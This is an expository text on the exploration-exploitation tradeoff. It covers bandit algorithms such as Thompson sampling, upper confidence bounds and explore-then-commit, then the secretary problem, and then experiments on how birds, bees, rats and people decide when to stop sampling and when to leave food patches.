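**Thompson sampling** draws one plausible mean for each arm from its current beliefs and chooses the arm with the highest draw. For Gaussian rewards and no prior information, the draw for arm i comes from a bell curve with mean mᵢ and variance 1/Nᵢ. The algorithm chooses each arm with the current probability that it is best, as in Thompson's proposal for dividing patients between treatments.

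These rules treat uncertainty differently. For example, out of 10,000 choices, an algorithm has tried arm A 1,000 times, with an average reward of 0.6. Arm B has an average reward of 0.4 after either 50 or 300 trials.

| Rule | Chance of choosing B next, after 50 trials of B | After 300 trials of B |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing epsilon-greedy (250/t) | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| Softmax (temperature 0.1) | 11.9% | 11.9% |
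| Upper confidence bound | 100% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 8.4% | 0.1% |

The upper confidence bound rule uses directed exploration: it favours an option because less is known about it. After 50 trials, B's bonus is 0.46 and A's is 0.07, so the rule chooses B. If B's average stays at 0.4, the algorithm returns to A after about 120 trials of B. Softmax and epsilon-greedy use random exploration, which makes choices more variable so that they depend less on estimated value. Softmax gives B the same chance in both cases because it doesn't use the number of trials, while under epsilon-greedy that chance changes only because time has passed. Thompson sampling also explores at random, but its choices become less variable as evidence accumulates.

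### Phases that reach the best rate

The result of Garivier and his colleagues covers algorithms that test both arms equally and then commit once. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Double Explore-then-Commit*, reach the best possible leading terms, 2 log(T)/Δ for an unknown gap and half of log(T)/Δ for a known one, by adding a second test. Their algorithm has four stages:

1. It tries both arms equally for a short time.
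2. It uses the apparent winner for a long time, which costs little if the winner really is better and gives an accurate estimate of its mean.
3. It tries only the rejected arm until that arm's average is clearly above or below this estimate.
4. It commits to the better one for good.

Most of the regret comes from the third stage. In that stage, only the rejected arm's average is still uncertain, as in an algorithm that never commits. The second test also gives another chance to an arm that was unlucky in the first.

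The guarantee may apply only at very long horizons. When the gap is unknown, *Double Explore-then-Commit* gets the best rate by ending the second stage at choice number (log T)², which is only 85 when T is 10,000. After so few trials, the standard error of the winner's average is still more than half the gap of 0.2. The theorem requires a much more accurate estimate, and for this gap its conditions hold only when the horizon exceeds 10⁸⁵ choices. The algorithm could still work well at shorter horizons, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

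Zhang and Ying (2023), in *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification*, still commit only once but change the sampling rule. Their algorithm explores with an upper confidence bound rule, so most of its trials go to the better arm. It then commits to the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that subtracts the uncertainty bonus. If the gap is unknown, it stops exploring once it has tried one arm slightly more than log(T) times as often as any other, which is at least nine times as often for T = 10,000. The leading term of its regret is also 2 log(T)/Δ, and the chance of committing to the wrong arm is of order 1/T.

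Garivier and his colleagues had already pointed out that a UCB rule that never stops testing is formally an explore-then-commit rule, but they set this case aside because UCB is a poor way to find out which arm is better. Zhang and Ying's algorithm does stop testing and commits only once, yet it avoids the factor of two, so that factor must come from sampling the arms equally before committing. In their experiments, the version with a stopping time set in advance, which requires a lower bound on the gap, had over 20% less regret than ordinary UCB. The leading term of the regret is the same for both, but UCB keeps testing poor arms long after it has enough evidence against them.

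### When results come in batches

An algorithm that never commits needs each result before it makes the next choice. In a clinical trial, doctors may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, so they treat patients in groups and update the plan between groups. Explore-then-commit suits such trials because it needs the results only when a phase ends. Jin and colleagues show that a batched form of their algorithm reaches the best leading term while the average number of batches stays below a fixed limit, however large T is.

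Keeping regret low for every possible gap takes more batches, but still few. In the worst case, the regret in a batch is roughly its length times the uncertainty left by the earlier batches. If the first batch ends at choice √T, the second can end at T^(3/4), because T^(3/4) choices, each with an error of about 1/T^(1/4), add up to a regret of about √T. By the same calculation, the third can end at T^(7/8). For 10,000 choices, the first four batches end at 100, 1,000, 3,162 and 5,623. The fifth covers the remaining 4,377 and adds a regret of about 58, which is below √T = 100. The number of batches needed grows like log log T, which in base 2 is 3.7 for ten thousand choices and 4.9 for a billion.

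Recent work finds the same threshold in more complicated problems. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) covers options such as the settings of a dial, where similar settings give similar rewards. About log log T batches are both necessary and sufficient, and choosing each batch's length based on earlier results brings essentially no improvement in the worst case. In *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025), the best option depends on information about each person, and the algorithm doesn't know how clearly the best option stands out. Batching raises the regret rate only if there are fewer than about log log T batches.

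These results assume that whoever runs the algorithm can plan the batches. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) studies batches whose lengths are imposed from outside. When an opponent may set the rewards, the best possible regret depends on the square root of the sum of the squared batch lengths. This quantity is 100 for 10,000 choices made one at a time and 1,000 for the same number made in batches of 100. An algorithm can match the best rate without knowing the batch lengths in advance. For bandits with fixed average rewards, the difficulty depends on how quickly the batches grow relative to what came before.

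### When the aim is to find the best arm

Keeping regret low and reliably finding the best arm are different aims. In best-arm identification, the algorithm samples the arms before choosing one, and the rewards during sampling don't count. Either the number of trials is fixed and the algorithm minimises the chance of error, or the permitted chance of error is fixed and the algorithm minimises the number of trials. For two Gaussian arms with equal variance, equal sampling is best, and reaching a small chance of error δ takes about (8/Δ²) log(1/δ) trials in total, where Δ is the gap between the arms' means. With a gap of 0.2, a 5% chance of error takes about 600 trials, and a 1 in 10,000 chance takes about 1,840. UCB is a poor choice here because it is designed to try the poorer arm as little as possible.

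Sometimes an algorithm has to earn rewards during the trials and also choose well at the end, by a date someone else sets. Jiang, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts*, give the example of online platforms before the European Union's data protection law took effect in May 2018. A platform had two years to test designs on a small group of users, and then needed one design for everybody under new legal costs. The best design during the test could therefore differ from the best one afterwards, and trials that helped with the final choice could lose money.

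Their algorithm reserves a set share of the test period for finding the best later option and uses the rest to earn as much as possible now. With K options, N test rounds and T rounds in all, the best worst-case regret follows one of three rates, apart from logarithmic factors:

- √(KT²/N) if the test is short, in which case the whole test should go to exploration.
- K^(1/3)(T − N)^(2/3) if both periods are long.
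- √(KT), as in an ordinary bandit problem, if the period after the commitment is short.

Fixing the reserved share in advance is enough to reach these rates, and adjusting it as results arrive does not improve them. A simple rule is also enough in the problem studied in *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (2025), where an algorithm has to learn which tests to run on a series of subjects. Exploring conflicts so directly with exploiting in this problem that no method can do better than a regret of order T^(2/3), which an ordinary explore-then-commit rule achieves.

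### The secretary problem

In the secretary problem, a strict two-phase rule is exactly optimal. An employer interviews n candidates in random order and can only rank each one against those already seen. She must accept or reject each candidate on the spot, cannot call anyone back, and succeeds only if she hires the very best. For large n, the best plan is to reject about the first 37% and then hire the next candidate who is better than everyone before.

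Suppose she rejects the first r candidates. The best candidate is equally likely to be in any position i. If i is later than r, the employer reaches and hires that person only if the best of the first i − 1 was among the r she rejected, which has probability r/(i − 1). Her chance of success is therefore

P = (r/n) × [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)].

With 10 candidates, the best plan is to reject the first three, and it succeeds 39.9% of the time. With many candidates, rejecting the first fraction x of them gives a success rate of −x log(x), which peaks at 1/e, or about 0.368, when x is also 1/e. In another 37% of cases, the best candidate is among those rejected at the start, and in the remaining 26%, the employer hires someone else before reaching the best candidate.

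The plan for the secretary problem switches only once from looking to choosing, because the case for stopping gets stronger with every interview. If candidate i of n is the best so far, the chance that this person is the best of all is i/n, which rises. The chance of success from waiting starts at about 37% and never increases, so once i/n is higher, it stays higher. A bandit algorithm collects a reward at every step and can go back to an arm it has neglected, so it doesn't have the same reason to reject early options outright or the same need to stop exploring for good.

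The 37% figure depends on these rules. If the employer could freely call candidates back, she would interview them all. If she could score each candidate and knew the distribution of scores in advance, she would not need to automatically reject the first candidates. She would accept a best-so-far candidate who scored above a threshold, lowering the threshold as fewer candidates remained. She would then choose the best candidate about 58% of the time.

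## How animals and people shift from sampling to settling

Biologists have to work out, by observing an animal's choices, what rule it uses to decide when to stop exploring. They usually give the animal a bandit problem, calculate what the best policy would do, and compare that with what the animal does.

### Great tits at two feeding places

In *Studies of foraging behaviour and time budgeting in Great Tits (Parus major)* (1979), Kacelnik gave great tits a choice of two feeding places in an aviary. Each had a perch and a disc that held food, and the food came after an unpredictable number of responses. John Krebs, Kacelnik and P. Taylor published an experiment of this kind in *Nature* in 1978.

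Kacelnik's predictions came from a program for an explore-then-commit problem, in which the bird tries both places equally before settling on one. The program works backwards from the end of the session to find the switch point that yields the most total food.

In a simplified case, a bird knows that one place gives food on 40% of hops and the other on 10%, but not which is which. It alternates between them and settles on one when that place's lead in pieces of food reaches a set number. Each extra piece multiplies by six the odds that the leading place is the better one, so a lead of one makes it 86% likely and a lead of two 97%. Requiring a larger lead means fewer mistakes but a longer test, so the best lead depends on the length of the session and on how different the places are.

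| Chance of food per hop at the two places | Hops in the session | Best lead before settling | Average hops spent sampling | Chance of settling on the better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 30 | 1 | 5 | 86% |
| 40% and 10% | 150 | 2 | 13 | 97% |
| 30% and 20% | 150 | 3 | 40 | 83% |

A bird should therefore sample longer when the session is longer or the two places are harder to tell apart. In the case shown in the last row, it should also accept a larger risk of choosing wrongly, because a wrong choice matters less and certainty takes longer to reach.

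The great tits came close to the program's predictions. In a separate experiment, Kacelnik found that they also responded to the time horizon. He compared whether the birds were maximising their total food over a period or the chance of food on the next response. A bird maximising only the chance of food on the next response would have no reason to sample longer in a longer session. The birds' behaviour was more consistent with maximising total food.

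The birds may not have worked out the optimum, since a simple habit can lead to nearly the same choices. Kacelnik therefore simulated several rules of thumb and compared them with real birds. Even a well-timed switch may have been gradual. The program assumes equal sampling followed by one decision, but a researcher can assign a decision point even to a bird whose preference changes gradually.

### Bumblebees keep visiting the poorer flower

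Bumblebees in a similar experiment never settled completely. Keasar, Rashkovich and colleagues (2002), in *Bees in two-armed bandit situations*, let 72 bees forage one at a time on ten blue and ten yellow artificial flowers. A full flower held a microlitre of sugar solution. After a bee emptied it, a computer refilled it with a probability that was fixed for each colour. Each bee made 300 visits under one pair of probabilities, such as 0.8 for one colour and 0.2 for the other.

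The bees could not tell from a distance which colour was better. Of the 53 that had a better colour to find, 27 chose it on their first visit, about as many as expected by chance. Their preference for it then grew gradually and levelled off after 150 to 200 visits. From then on they visited the better colour more often, but on average they kept visiting the other one too, except when one colour always gave a reward and the other never did. In that condition, the bees almost entirely stopped visiting the empty flowers.

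They specialised more when one colour gave food three or four times as often as the other than when it gave food twice as often. This fits a model by Dan Cohen, who co-wrote the paper, in which sampling is more useful when food sources are similar. They also specialised more with refill probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 than with 0.4 and 0.2. Both pairs have the same ratio, but the first has twice the difference and twice the average amount of food.

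Nothing changed during a session, so continued sampling only reduced the bees' food. A bee that makes 82% of its visits to flowers that pay 80% of the time, and the rest to flowers that pay 20%, gets food on 69% of visits, compared with 80% if it stays with the better colour. It could also have returned to the same flower every time, because the flowers refilled within about two seconds. Real flowers refill slowly and competitors empty them, so sampling other colours and moving between flowers make more sense in a meadow. Keasar and colleagues suggest that occasional visits to other species let bees notice changes in nectar and save them from flying past nearby flowers to reach distant ones. The experiment didn't test either benefit.

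The 82% comes from their simulation of a simple learning rule called Rescorla–Wagner. A simulated bee estimates how likely each colour of flower is to be full. After each visit it moves that colour's estimate 2% of the way towards 1 if the flower was full, or towards 0 if it was empty. It then chooses between the colours in proportion to the two estimates. With refill probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the estimates settle near those values, so about a fifth of visits go to the poorer colour however long the session lasts. The bee stops visiting a colour only if its flowers are never full. The rule reproduces the bees' general pattern, including the exception, without any schedule for reducing exploration. It gets some details wrong. For example, it predicts the same 67% preference for 0.8 against 0.4 as for 0.4 against 0.2, but the real bees specialised more in the first case.

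Two simpler rules matched the bees' behaviour less well. In one, the bee switches colours with a fixed probability, regardless of what it has just found, and returns at once if the new colour gives no reward. But when the colours gave rewards with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, bees switched after 20% of single rewarded visits and only 10% of runs of four rewarded visits. In the other rule, the bee leaves after a set number of empty flowers in a row, but bees were no more likely to switch after two empty flowers than after one. Their last reward hardly affected whether they switched early in the session, but it usually did later. The bees were evidently using more than their last few visits.

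The experiments differ in too many ways to show that great tits are better at bandit problems than bumblebees. Kacelnik compared his birds with a model that commits to one place for the rest of the session. Keasar and colleagues measured the share of visits after preferences had levelled off, which reveals any remaining sampling.

### The Horizon Task

In an ordinary bandit problem, a person usually knows least about the options that have done badly, because she has stopped choosing them. If she picks one, a researcher can't easily tell whether she wanted information or made a careless choice. Robert Wilson and colleagues designed the Horizon Task in 2014 to separate directed from random exploration.

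In the task that Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Random Exploration is Random*, participants play many short games, each with two new slot machines. Each machine pays between 1 and 100 points, varying around its own average with a standard deviation of 8. The two averages differ by 4 to 30 points. For the first four trials of each game, the computer decides which machine participants play. They then have either one or six free choices, and they know how many.

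The four instructed trials control what she has learned before her first free choice. In some games she sees one machine once and the other three times, so her estimate of the first one's average is much less certain, with a standard error of 8 points compared with 4.6 for the other. In other games she sees each machine twice.

The researchers compare the first free choice in the short and long games. At that point, participants have seen the same kinds of evidence in both, and the games differ only in how many choices remain.

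- **Directed exploration** shows up in the games with unequal information. If people choose the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices left, they are putting a higher value on information they can still use.
- **Random exploration** shows up most clearly in the games with equal information. Neither machine is more informative there, so a preference for information can't explain why people pick the machine with the lower average more often in long games.

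The standard model represents directed exploration with an information bonus, which adds points to the less familiar machine, and random exploration with a noise parameter, which sets how strongly the difference in points affects the choice. If one machine is ahead by 8 points, a person with a noise level of 4 chooses it 88% of the time, and a person with a noise level of 8 chooses it 73% of the time.

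Luo and colleagues combined data from earlier studies, with 1,392 participants aged 10 to 74 and 169,376 games. Participants sought out the less familiar machine more and chose less consistently in long games than in short ones, which confirms Wilson's original result on a much larger scale. People explore more in both ways when they can use what they learn.

Two other studies found a similar effect of the horizon. In *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, people with more choices ahead picked the most valuable option less often. They more often picked a low-value option or one they had seen fewer samples of. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* reports the same shift towards novel and low-value options in a game called Maggie's Farm.

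### How random is random exploration?

The noise parameter covers everything that the standard model can't predict. A person might follow a complicated but perfectly regular rule, and a model with three parameters would count much of their behaviour as noise. Luo and colleagues therefore trained several kinds of neural network to predict the same choices. If the extra variability in long games came from regular behaviour that the standard model missed, the networks should have predicted choices in long games nearly as well as those in short ones.

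| Method of predicting the first free choice | Correct with one free choice | Correct with six free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, same settings for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Standard model, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks, without knowing who is playing | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Networks that know who is playing | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Networks that also carry over earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% |

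Networks given the players' identities predicted long games about two percentage points better than the standard model. Even so, their accuracy was six points lower in long games than in short ones. Information from earlier games didn't close that gap either.

The gap also appeared in participants' first games, before anyone had practised, although this evidence is weaker. In these games, the networks were right 82.8% of the time in short games and 75.3% in long ones. The researchers tested the networks on a tenth of all games, which included only about 140 first games, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The main comparisons use over a hundred times as many games.

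The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, a choice that a network can't predict from points and past choices may still depend on where the person was looking or whether she was bored. In an earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues had people play identical games twice. Some of the variability was consistent from one time to the next, but a substantial part was not. Mistakes in learning the averages could also make choices look random. The instructed trials have the same structure in long and short games, though, so this would explain the gap only if people learned less accurately in long games.

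In the long games, choices generally became easier to predict from the first free choice to the sixth. People may have explored less as the remaining choices ran out, but they also knew more about the machines by the sixth choice, which alone would make their choices more consistent. Even the last choice was less predictable than the single choice in a short game, although information gained from either could not be used later. This may be partly because the network had to predict all six choices from the four instructed trials and its own earlier predictions, without data on what each person had found in the meantime.

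### When exploring looks like staying put

In the Horizon Task, people make at most six free choices. Hudja and Woods, whose simulations of the best policy appeared earlier, also had 215 American college students play longer games. The students drew tickets from boxes, and each red ticket was worth 50 cents. They knew that each box was equally likely to hold any proportion of red tickets, and the screen showed how many red and blue tickets they had drawn from each box. Each student played 30 games, with either two or three boxes. Some games lasted exactly 25 draws. Others had a 4% chance of ending after each draw, so they also averaged 25 draws.

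Hudja and Woods counted a choice as experimentation if the student took a box with a lower expected reward than another box. The figures below are for the 54 students who chose between two boxes in a game with no fixed end.

| | Draws 2–10 | Draws 11–25 | After draw 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimentation: students | 26% | 17% | 13% |
| Experimentation: best policy | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Switching boxes: students | 20% | 10% | 6% |
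| Switching boxes: best policy | 25% | 8% | 3% |
| Drawing from the truly better box: students | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| Drawing from the truly better box: best policy | 73% | 83% | 88% |

The students improved over the course of a game, and their experimentation fell by half. Each game had a 4% chance of ending after every draw, so the expected number of remaining draws was always the same, and experimentation can't have fallen because time was running out. Growing knowledge of the boxes is enough to make exploration decline, and it does so under the best policy too.

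The students experimented far more at every stage than the best policy requires. Someone who otherwise followed that policy would have to pick a box at random about a third of the time to experiment this much. Yet the students didn't switch boxes unusually often, and in the first ten draws they switched less than they would have under the best policy.

These results are consistent because a person can choose the worse box by staying with it. Suppose a student draws two blue tickets from the left box. The expected chance of drawing a red ticket from that box is now 1/4, while the chance for the untouched right box is still 1/2. Hudja and Woods count another draw from the left box as experimentation, even though the right box is more promising and less familiar.

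Hudja and Woods found direct evidence of this inertia. With the results from each box held constant, students were more likely to choose a box if they had chosen it last. When two boxes had the same expected reward, the best policy was to choose the less familiar one, but students who had just drawn from the more familiar box switched less than 20% of the time. Students were still more likely to switch after a failure (21% of the time) than after a success (6%), though the best policy would not switch after a success. Both rates fell as the game went on.

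Hudja and Woods first compared 14 existing strategies. Most students seemed to follow either a rule based on the last result or a form of reinforcement learning, in which students become more likely to choose boxes that have paid more. Neither fully described their behaviour, so Hudja and Woods added a bias towards repeating the previous choice. Two strategies with this bias, one based on comparing expected rewards and the other on learning from accumulated rewards, fitted a large majority of students better than the other strategies.

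### Two different tests of the horizon

With two boxes, a fixed end to the game made no significant difference. In fixed-length games, students experimented on 25% of draws 2 to 10 and 16% of draws 11 to 25, almost the same as in open-ended games. With three boxes there were some differences, but they disappeared once Hudja and Woods allowed for how far into the game each choice came.

This need not conflict with the Horizon Task, in which the number of remaining choices clearly matters, because the two experiments changed different things. The Horizon Task compares six remaining choices with one, while Hudja and Woods kept the average length of the game at 25 draws and changed only whether the students knew when it would end.

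A small difference should still have appeared towards the end, because in a game of fixed length the remaining draws run down to zero. In draws 11 to 25, the best policy is to experiment 2% of the time if the end is fixed and 4% if it is open, but the students experimented several times as often as either. An average over 15 draws also obscures much of what happens in the last two or three.

The Horizon Task makes the contrast much easier to notice because the same people play long and short games, and the researchers look at the one choice where the difference matters most. Hudja and Woods gave each student only one type of ending, so their result doesn't show that people ignore the horizon. It suggests that in a longer game most of the decline in exploration comes from what people have learned, and that any adjustment for the approaching end is hard to see.

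The experiments' results on directed exploration also seem to conflict. People favoured the less familiar machine in the Horizon Task's long games, but students with two equally good boxes mostly stayed with the familiar one. In the Horizon Task, a computer makes the first four choices, so participants may have less of a habit of choosing one machine. Nobody has tested this explanation by adding a bias towards repeating the last choice to one task and removing it from the other.

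### Too much exploration

In *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation*, Ding, Feng and Rong (2022) also found that people explore too long. They ran experiments with 801 people and nearly 110,000 choices. In the main experiment, 123 students chose between two options for 100 or 200 rounds. The options gave a point with probabilities of either 0.4 and 0.5 or 0.6 and 0.4. The screen showed the full history, the average for each option and the number of rounds, so the students didn't have to rely on memory.

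On average, the 123 students took the option with the better record 65% of the time, and only two always took it. Students took it more often in the second half of the game than in the first, and more often when its lead was larger.

To measure how quickly exploration fades, Ding and colleagues assumed that a person adds a random amount to each option's average and picks the higher total. After k trials of an option, the size of the random amount is proportional to

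1/(k + 1)^α.

If α is 0.5, this is Thompson sampling for Gaussian rewards. If α is smaller, exploration fades more slowly. After 99 trials, the random amount has shrunk to 40% of its original size if α is 0.2, 10% if α is 0.5, and 0.01% if α is 2.

Exploring too much and exploring too little lead to different losses. With α = 0.2, a simulated player keeps returning to the worse option and loses a little reward in almost every game. With α = 2, most players settle quickly on the better option, but about 15% get stuck on the worse one after some bad luck at the start. Over very long games, exploring too little loses much more reward. Ding and colleagues proved that regret grows only like a power of log T if α is below 0.5, but almost in proportion to T if α is above it. In games of 100 or 200 rounds, there is less time to make up for the reward lost while exploring, and the best value of α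 is usually above 0.5.

When Ding and colleagues fitted α to each participant, they found that exploration typically faded more slowly than it should have. Some of this may be caution, because exploring longer reduces the risk of a very poor total in exchange for a slightly lower average. They attribute another part to errors.

Inertia complicates this result as well. In the model, a choice depends on each option's average and number of trials, but not on which option the person chose last. Staying with an option after it has fallen behind can therefore count only as exploration. The students earned less than they could have, but the fitted α doesn't measure how many of their poor choices were attempts to learn.

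Ding and colleagues also estimated α separately for the two halves of the game and found no reliable difference. People thus seem to explore less as they gain experience with each option, with little extra adjustment for the time left. This agrees with what Hudja and Woods found when they changed the type of ending.

### A sudden switch or a gradual one

The averages in all these experiments change gradually, but this doesn't show that each individual changes gradually. Suppose ten bees each switch suddenly and for good to the better flower, one at visit 10, another at visit 20, and so on up to visit 100. The average preference will rise gradually even though every bee switched suddenly. Keasar and colleagues warn that the averages in their own learning curves hide differences between bees. When both colours gave a reward half the time, two of their nine bees visited only yellow flowers at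 the end, one preferred yellow and six preferred blue.

Individual animals can switch suddenly or gradually. In *Behavioral flexibility and problem solving in an invasive bird*, grackles learned that a gold tube held food and a silver one did not. A bird called Refresco chose silver on his first trial and gold on every trial after that. The other birds made fewer wrong choices over time, though one, Horchata, began exploring again near the end. Where colour reliably marks the food, one mistake can teach a bird which tube to choose, so a sudden switch is easy to explain. We can't tell from Refresco's record what he would do if both tubes sometimes held food.

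In 2011, Michael Lee and colleagues built a model of human choice in which a person switches once from exploring to exploiting. The switch matters when one of two options has both more successes and more failures than the other because the person has tried it more often. Before the switch, she usually chooses the less familiar option, and after it the more familiar one. If one option has more successes and fewer failures, she usually chooses it throughout. The model described both people and the optimal policy well in short games. It is useful because it summarizes a person's whole pattern of exploration in one number, the trial at which she switches.

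A switch point can fit a person's choices well even if nothing in their mind changes at that trial, because someone who gradually becomes less willing to try the unfamiliar option will also have a best-fitting switch point. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to compare the choices just before and after that point, which should differ sharply if the change was sudden and be mixed if it was gradual. Short games provide few choices to compare, and the random variability in the Horizon Task would blur even a sudden change.

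In the "observe or bet" task, which Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards introduced in 1966, a person chooses on each trial either to watch two lights or to bet on one of them. This makes exploring easier to distinguish from exploiting than in an ordinary bandit problem, where a person can shift from gathering information to earning rewards without any visible break.

If the lights' probabilities never change, the best plan is to do all the observing first. An observation can improve only the bets that come after it, so moving an observation ahead of a bet makes that bet better informed without changing the number of bets.

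Suppose one of two lights comes on 75% of the time, but the person doesn't know which. A correct bet wins a point, a wrong one loses a point, and there are 50 trials. If she observes until one light has come on three more times than the other, she needs about six observations. She then bets on that light for the remaining 44 trials, has a 96% chance of having picked the right one, and expects to win about 20.6 points. If she stopped at a lead of two, she would win 18.7 points on average. Waiting for a lead of four earns almost exactly as many points as a lead of three, so observing slightly too long barely lowers her expected score.

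Tversky and Edwards found that people observed much more than the best plan required and kept mixing observations with bets. People have good reason to keep observing if they suspect that the lights might change. If the two lights have a 5% chance of swapping probabilities on each trial, the advantage from knowing which light is better shrinks by 10% per trial, so less than half remains after seven trials. The best plan is then to alternate between periods of observing and betting.

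In 2016, Daniel Navarro, Ben Newell and Christin Schulze compared the two versions of the game. Many people used poor strategies in their first game, but after a little practice most came close to the right strategy for each version. They did their observing early when the lights were stable, and kept returning to it when the lights could change.

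## Finding, using and leaving patches of food or memories

A forager that has learned everything about its surroundings may still have to keep moving, because it eats the food in each place it visits. A bird on a berry bush finds berries quickly at first, then more slowly as they run out. It loses time flying between bushes if it leaves each one too early, and searching for the last few berries if it stays too long.

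### The marginal value theorem

The marginal value theorem gives the length of stay that brings in the most food per minute in the long run. Let g(t) be the food a forager has gained after t minutes in a patch, and τ the travel time to the next patch. If all patches are alike, each cycle takes t + τ minutes, and the long-run rate of gain is

R(t) = g(t) / (t + τ).

This rate is highest where its derivative is zero, which happens when

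g′(t) = g(t) / (t + τ).

The left side is the forager's rate of gain when it leaves the patch, and the right side is its average rate over the whole cycle, including travel. Staying another minute raises the average while the patch yields more than the average, and lowers it once the patch yields less.

Suppose a bush has G berries, and the forager has picked Gt/(t + h) of them after t minutes, where h is the time it takes to pick half. Its picking rate is then Gh/(t + h)². Setting this equal to the average rate, Gt/[(t + h)(t + τ)], where τ is the travel time between bushes, and cancelling gives h(t + τ) = t(t + h), or t² = hτ. The best time to stay is therefore √(hτ) minutes.

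If h is 4 minutes and travel takes 9, the forager should stay for 6 minutes. With 100 berries on each bush, it picks 60 per visit and averages 4 a minute including travel, which is also how fast it is picking when it leaves. If travel takes 25 minutes, it should stay for 10, and it then picks 71 berries per visit and averages 2 a minute.

The next table shows what happens with a travel time of 9 minutes if the forager gets the length of stay wrong.

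| Minutes on each bush | Berries per bush | Berries per minute, including travel | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.9 | 3.57 | 11% |
| 4 | 50.0 | 3.85 | 4% |
| 6 | 60.0 | 4.00 | none |
| 9 | 69.2 | 3.85 | 4% |
| 12 | 75.0 | 3.57 | 11% |

Leaving three minutes early costs nearly three times as much as leaving three minutes late.

When patches differ, the forager should leave each one when its rate of gain falls to the same level, rather than after the same amount of time. In a habitat that yields an average of 4 berries a minute, it should spend about 10 minutes on a bush with 200 berries, 6 minutes on one with 100 and 1 minute on one with 25. It should ignore any bush with fewer than 16 berries, because even the first ones would come at less than 4 a minute.

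The forager in this calculation learns nothing and leaves each bush only because its food runs low. Real animals may have to learn how a patch runs down, but even then they have to leave each time it does. In *The effects of prey depletion on the patch choice*, Kamil and Yoerg (1985) gave four blue jays a choice between two sets of slides, some of which showed a moth. Pecking at a moth earned a piece of mealworm. In one set, a quarter of the slides had moths throughout the session. In the other, about half did at first, but the moths ran out after 10 to 14 of the session's 36 trials. In the first ten sessions with this arrangement, the jays did not settle on one set until around trial 29. By the seventh block of ten sessions, they had learned to begin with the set that was richer at first, but they still had to switch during each session, settling on the steady set around trial 17.

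### Starlings with short memories

To use the theorem, a forager needs an estimate of its average rate of gain, which depends on its own behaviour. It can improve this estimate by repeated correction. In the example above, a forager that expects only 1 berry a minute will stay on its first bush for 16 minutes and average 3.2 berries a minute. If it then leaves the next bush when its rate of gain falls to 3.2, it will stay for 7.2 minutes and average 3.97. One more correction brings its stay almost exactly to the best length.

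Many animals stay longer in a patch when travel between patches takes longer. *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* (2025) cites an experiment by Richard Cowie in which great tits stayed longer at artificial trees as travel time increased, following the curve predicted by the marginal value theorem. In a field experiment, Kacelnik trained parent starlings to collect mealworms from a dispenser that delivered them more and more slowly. The birds took more worms per visit when the dispenser was further from the nest, in close agreement with the theorem.

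Kacelnik kept travel time the same throughout each session, so a starling that remembered only its last trip would have done as well as one that kept a long-run average. Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues (1990) separated the two possibilities in *Starlings exploiting patches* by varying travel time. Before it could feed, each of six starlings had to fly between two perches either 5 or 60 times, chosen at random each time. The bird then hopped on another perch for food, and each item took more hops than the last. The first item came after one hop, the fourth after 14 in total and the sixth after 54.

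Under these conditions, the length of the last trip doesn't predict the length of the next one, and the bird can't get back the effort it has already spent. The best policy is therefore to take the same number of items on every visit. The starlings instead took about 0.8 more items after a long trip than after a short one, and earlier trips had no measurable effect.

The birds might have had more room in their crops after a long trip. To test this, Cuthill and colleagues gave six other starlings a patch where every item took five hops and the food stopped after five items. These birds usually took all five items, the best policy in that patch, however long the trip was. This ruled out crop space as the explanation.

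A short memory may still help starlings in the wild. If long trips tend to follow long trips, for example because a bird is in a poor part of a wood, the last trip helps predict the next. Cuthill and colleagues calculated that responding to recent trips works better in a wide range of conditions than using a fixed average, if the forager doesn't know how quickly travel times change.

In *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task*, Constantino and Daw (2015) tested how people learn when to leave a patch. Players harvested apples from a tree that yielded fewer each time, and could move to a fresh tree after a delay. The researchers varied the conditions between blocks of the game and compared how well two learning rules matched the players' choices.

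Under the first rule, a player keeps a running average of reward and leaves a patch when they expect the next harvest to yield less than that average. At every time step, including during travel, the average moves a fraction α of the way towards the latest reward, as the simulated bumblebees' estimates did.

The second rule was temporal-difference learning, the leading account of reward learning in neuroscience. Under this rule, a player learns a separate long-run value for each action in each situation, and corrects each estimate using the next reward and the next estimate. The running average explained people's decisions better.

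A running average could also produce the starlings' behaviour. If α is 0.05 per flight, a bird's estimate falls to 77% of its starting value after 5 flights without food and to 5% after 60. After a long trip, the bird therefore accepts a lower rate of food before leaving, so it stays longer. If α is 0.001, the estimate is still 94% of its starting value after 60 flights, so the last trip makes little difference. The starlings responded less strongly than the theorem predicts for a bird that treats its last trip as typical, which would fit some influence from a longer average.

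### Staying too long

Foragers usually stay longer in a patch when it is richer or when the next one takes longer to reach, as the marginal value theorem predicts, but they often stay longer than is optimal. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed three experiments. In two of them, 39 people collected milk and 29 collected berries in computer games, and in the third, eight rats pressed a lever for sugar water. All three groups stayed longer in better patches and in poorer environments, but they also overstayed.

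Foragers do not always overstay. In *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* (2023), rats stayed too long when travel was short but left too early when it was long. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* (2024) compared 52 people with 18 gerbils in similar tasks and found that some of the people overstayed but the gerbils did not. A general preference for staying therefore can't be the whole explanation.

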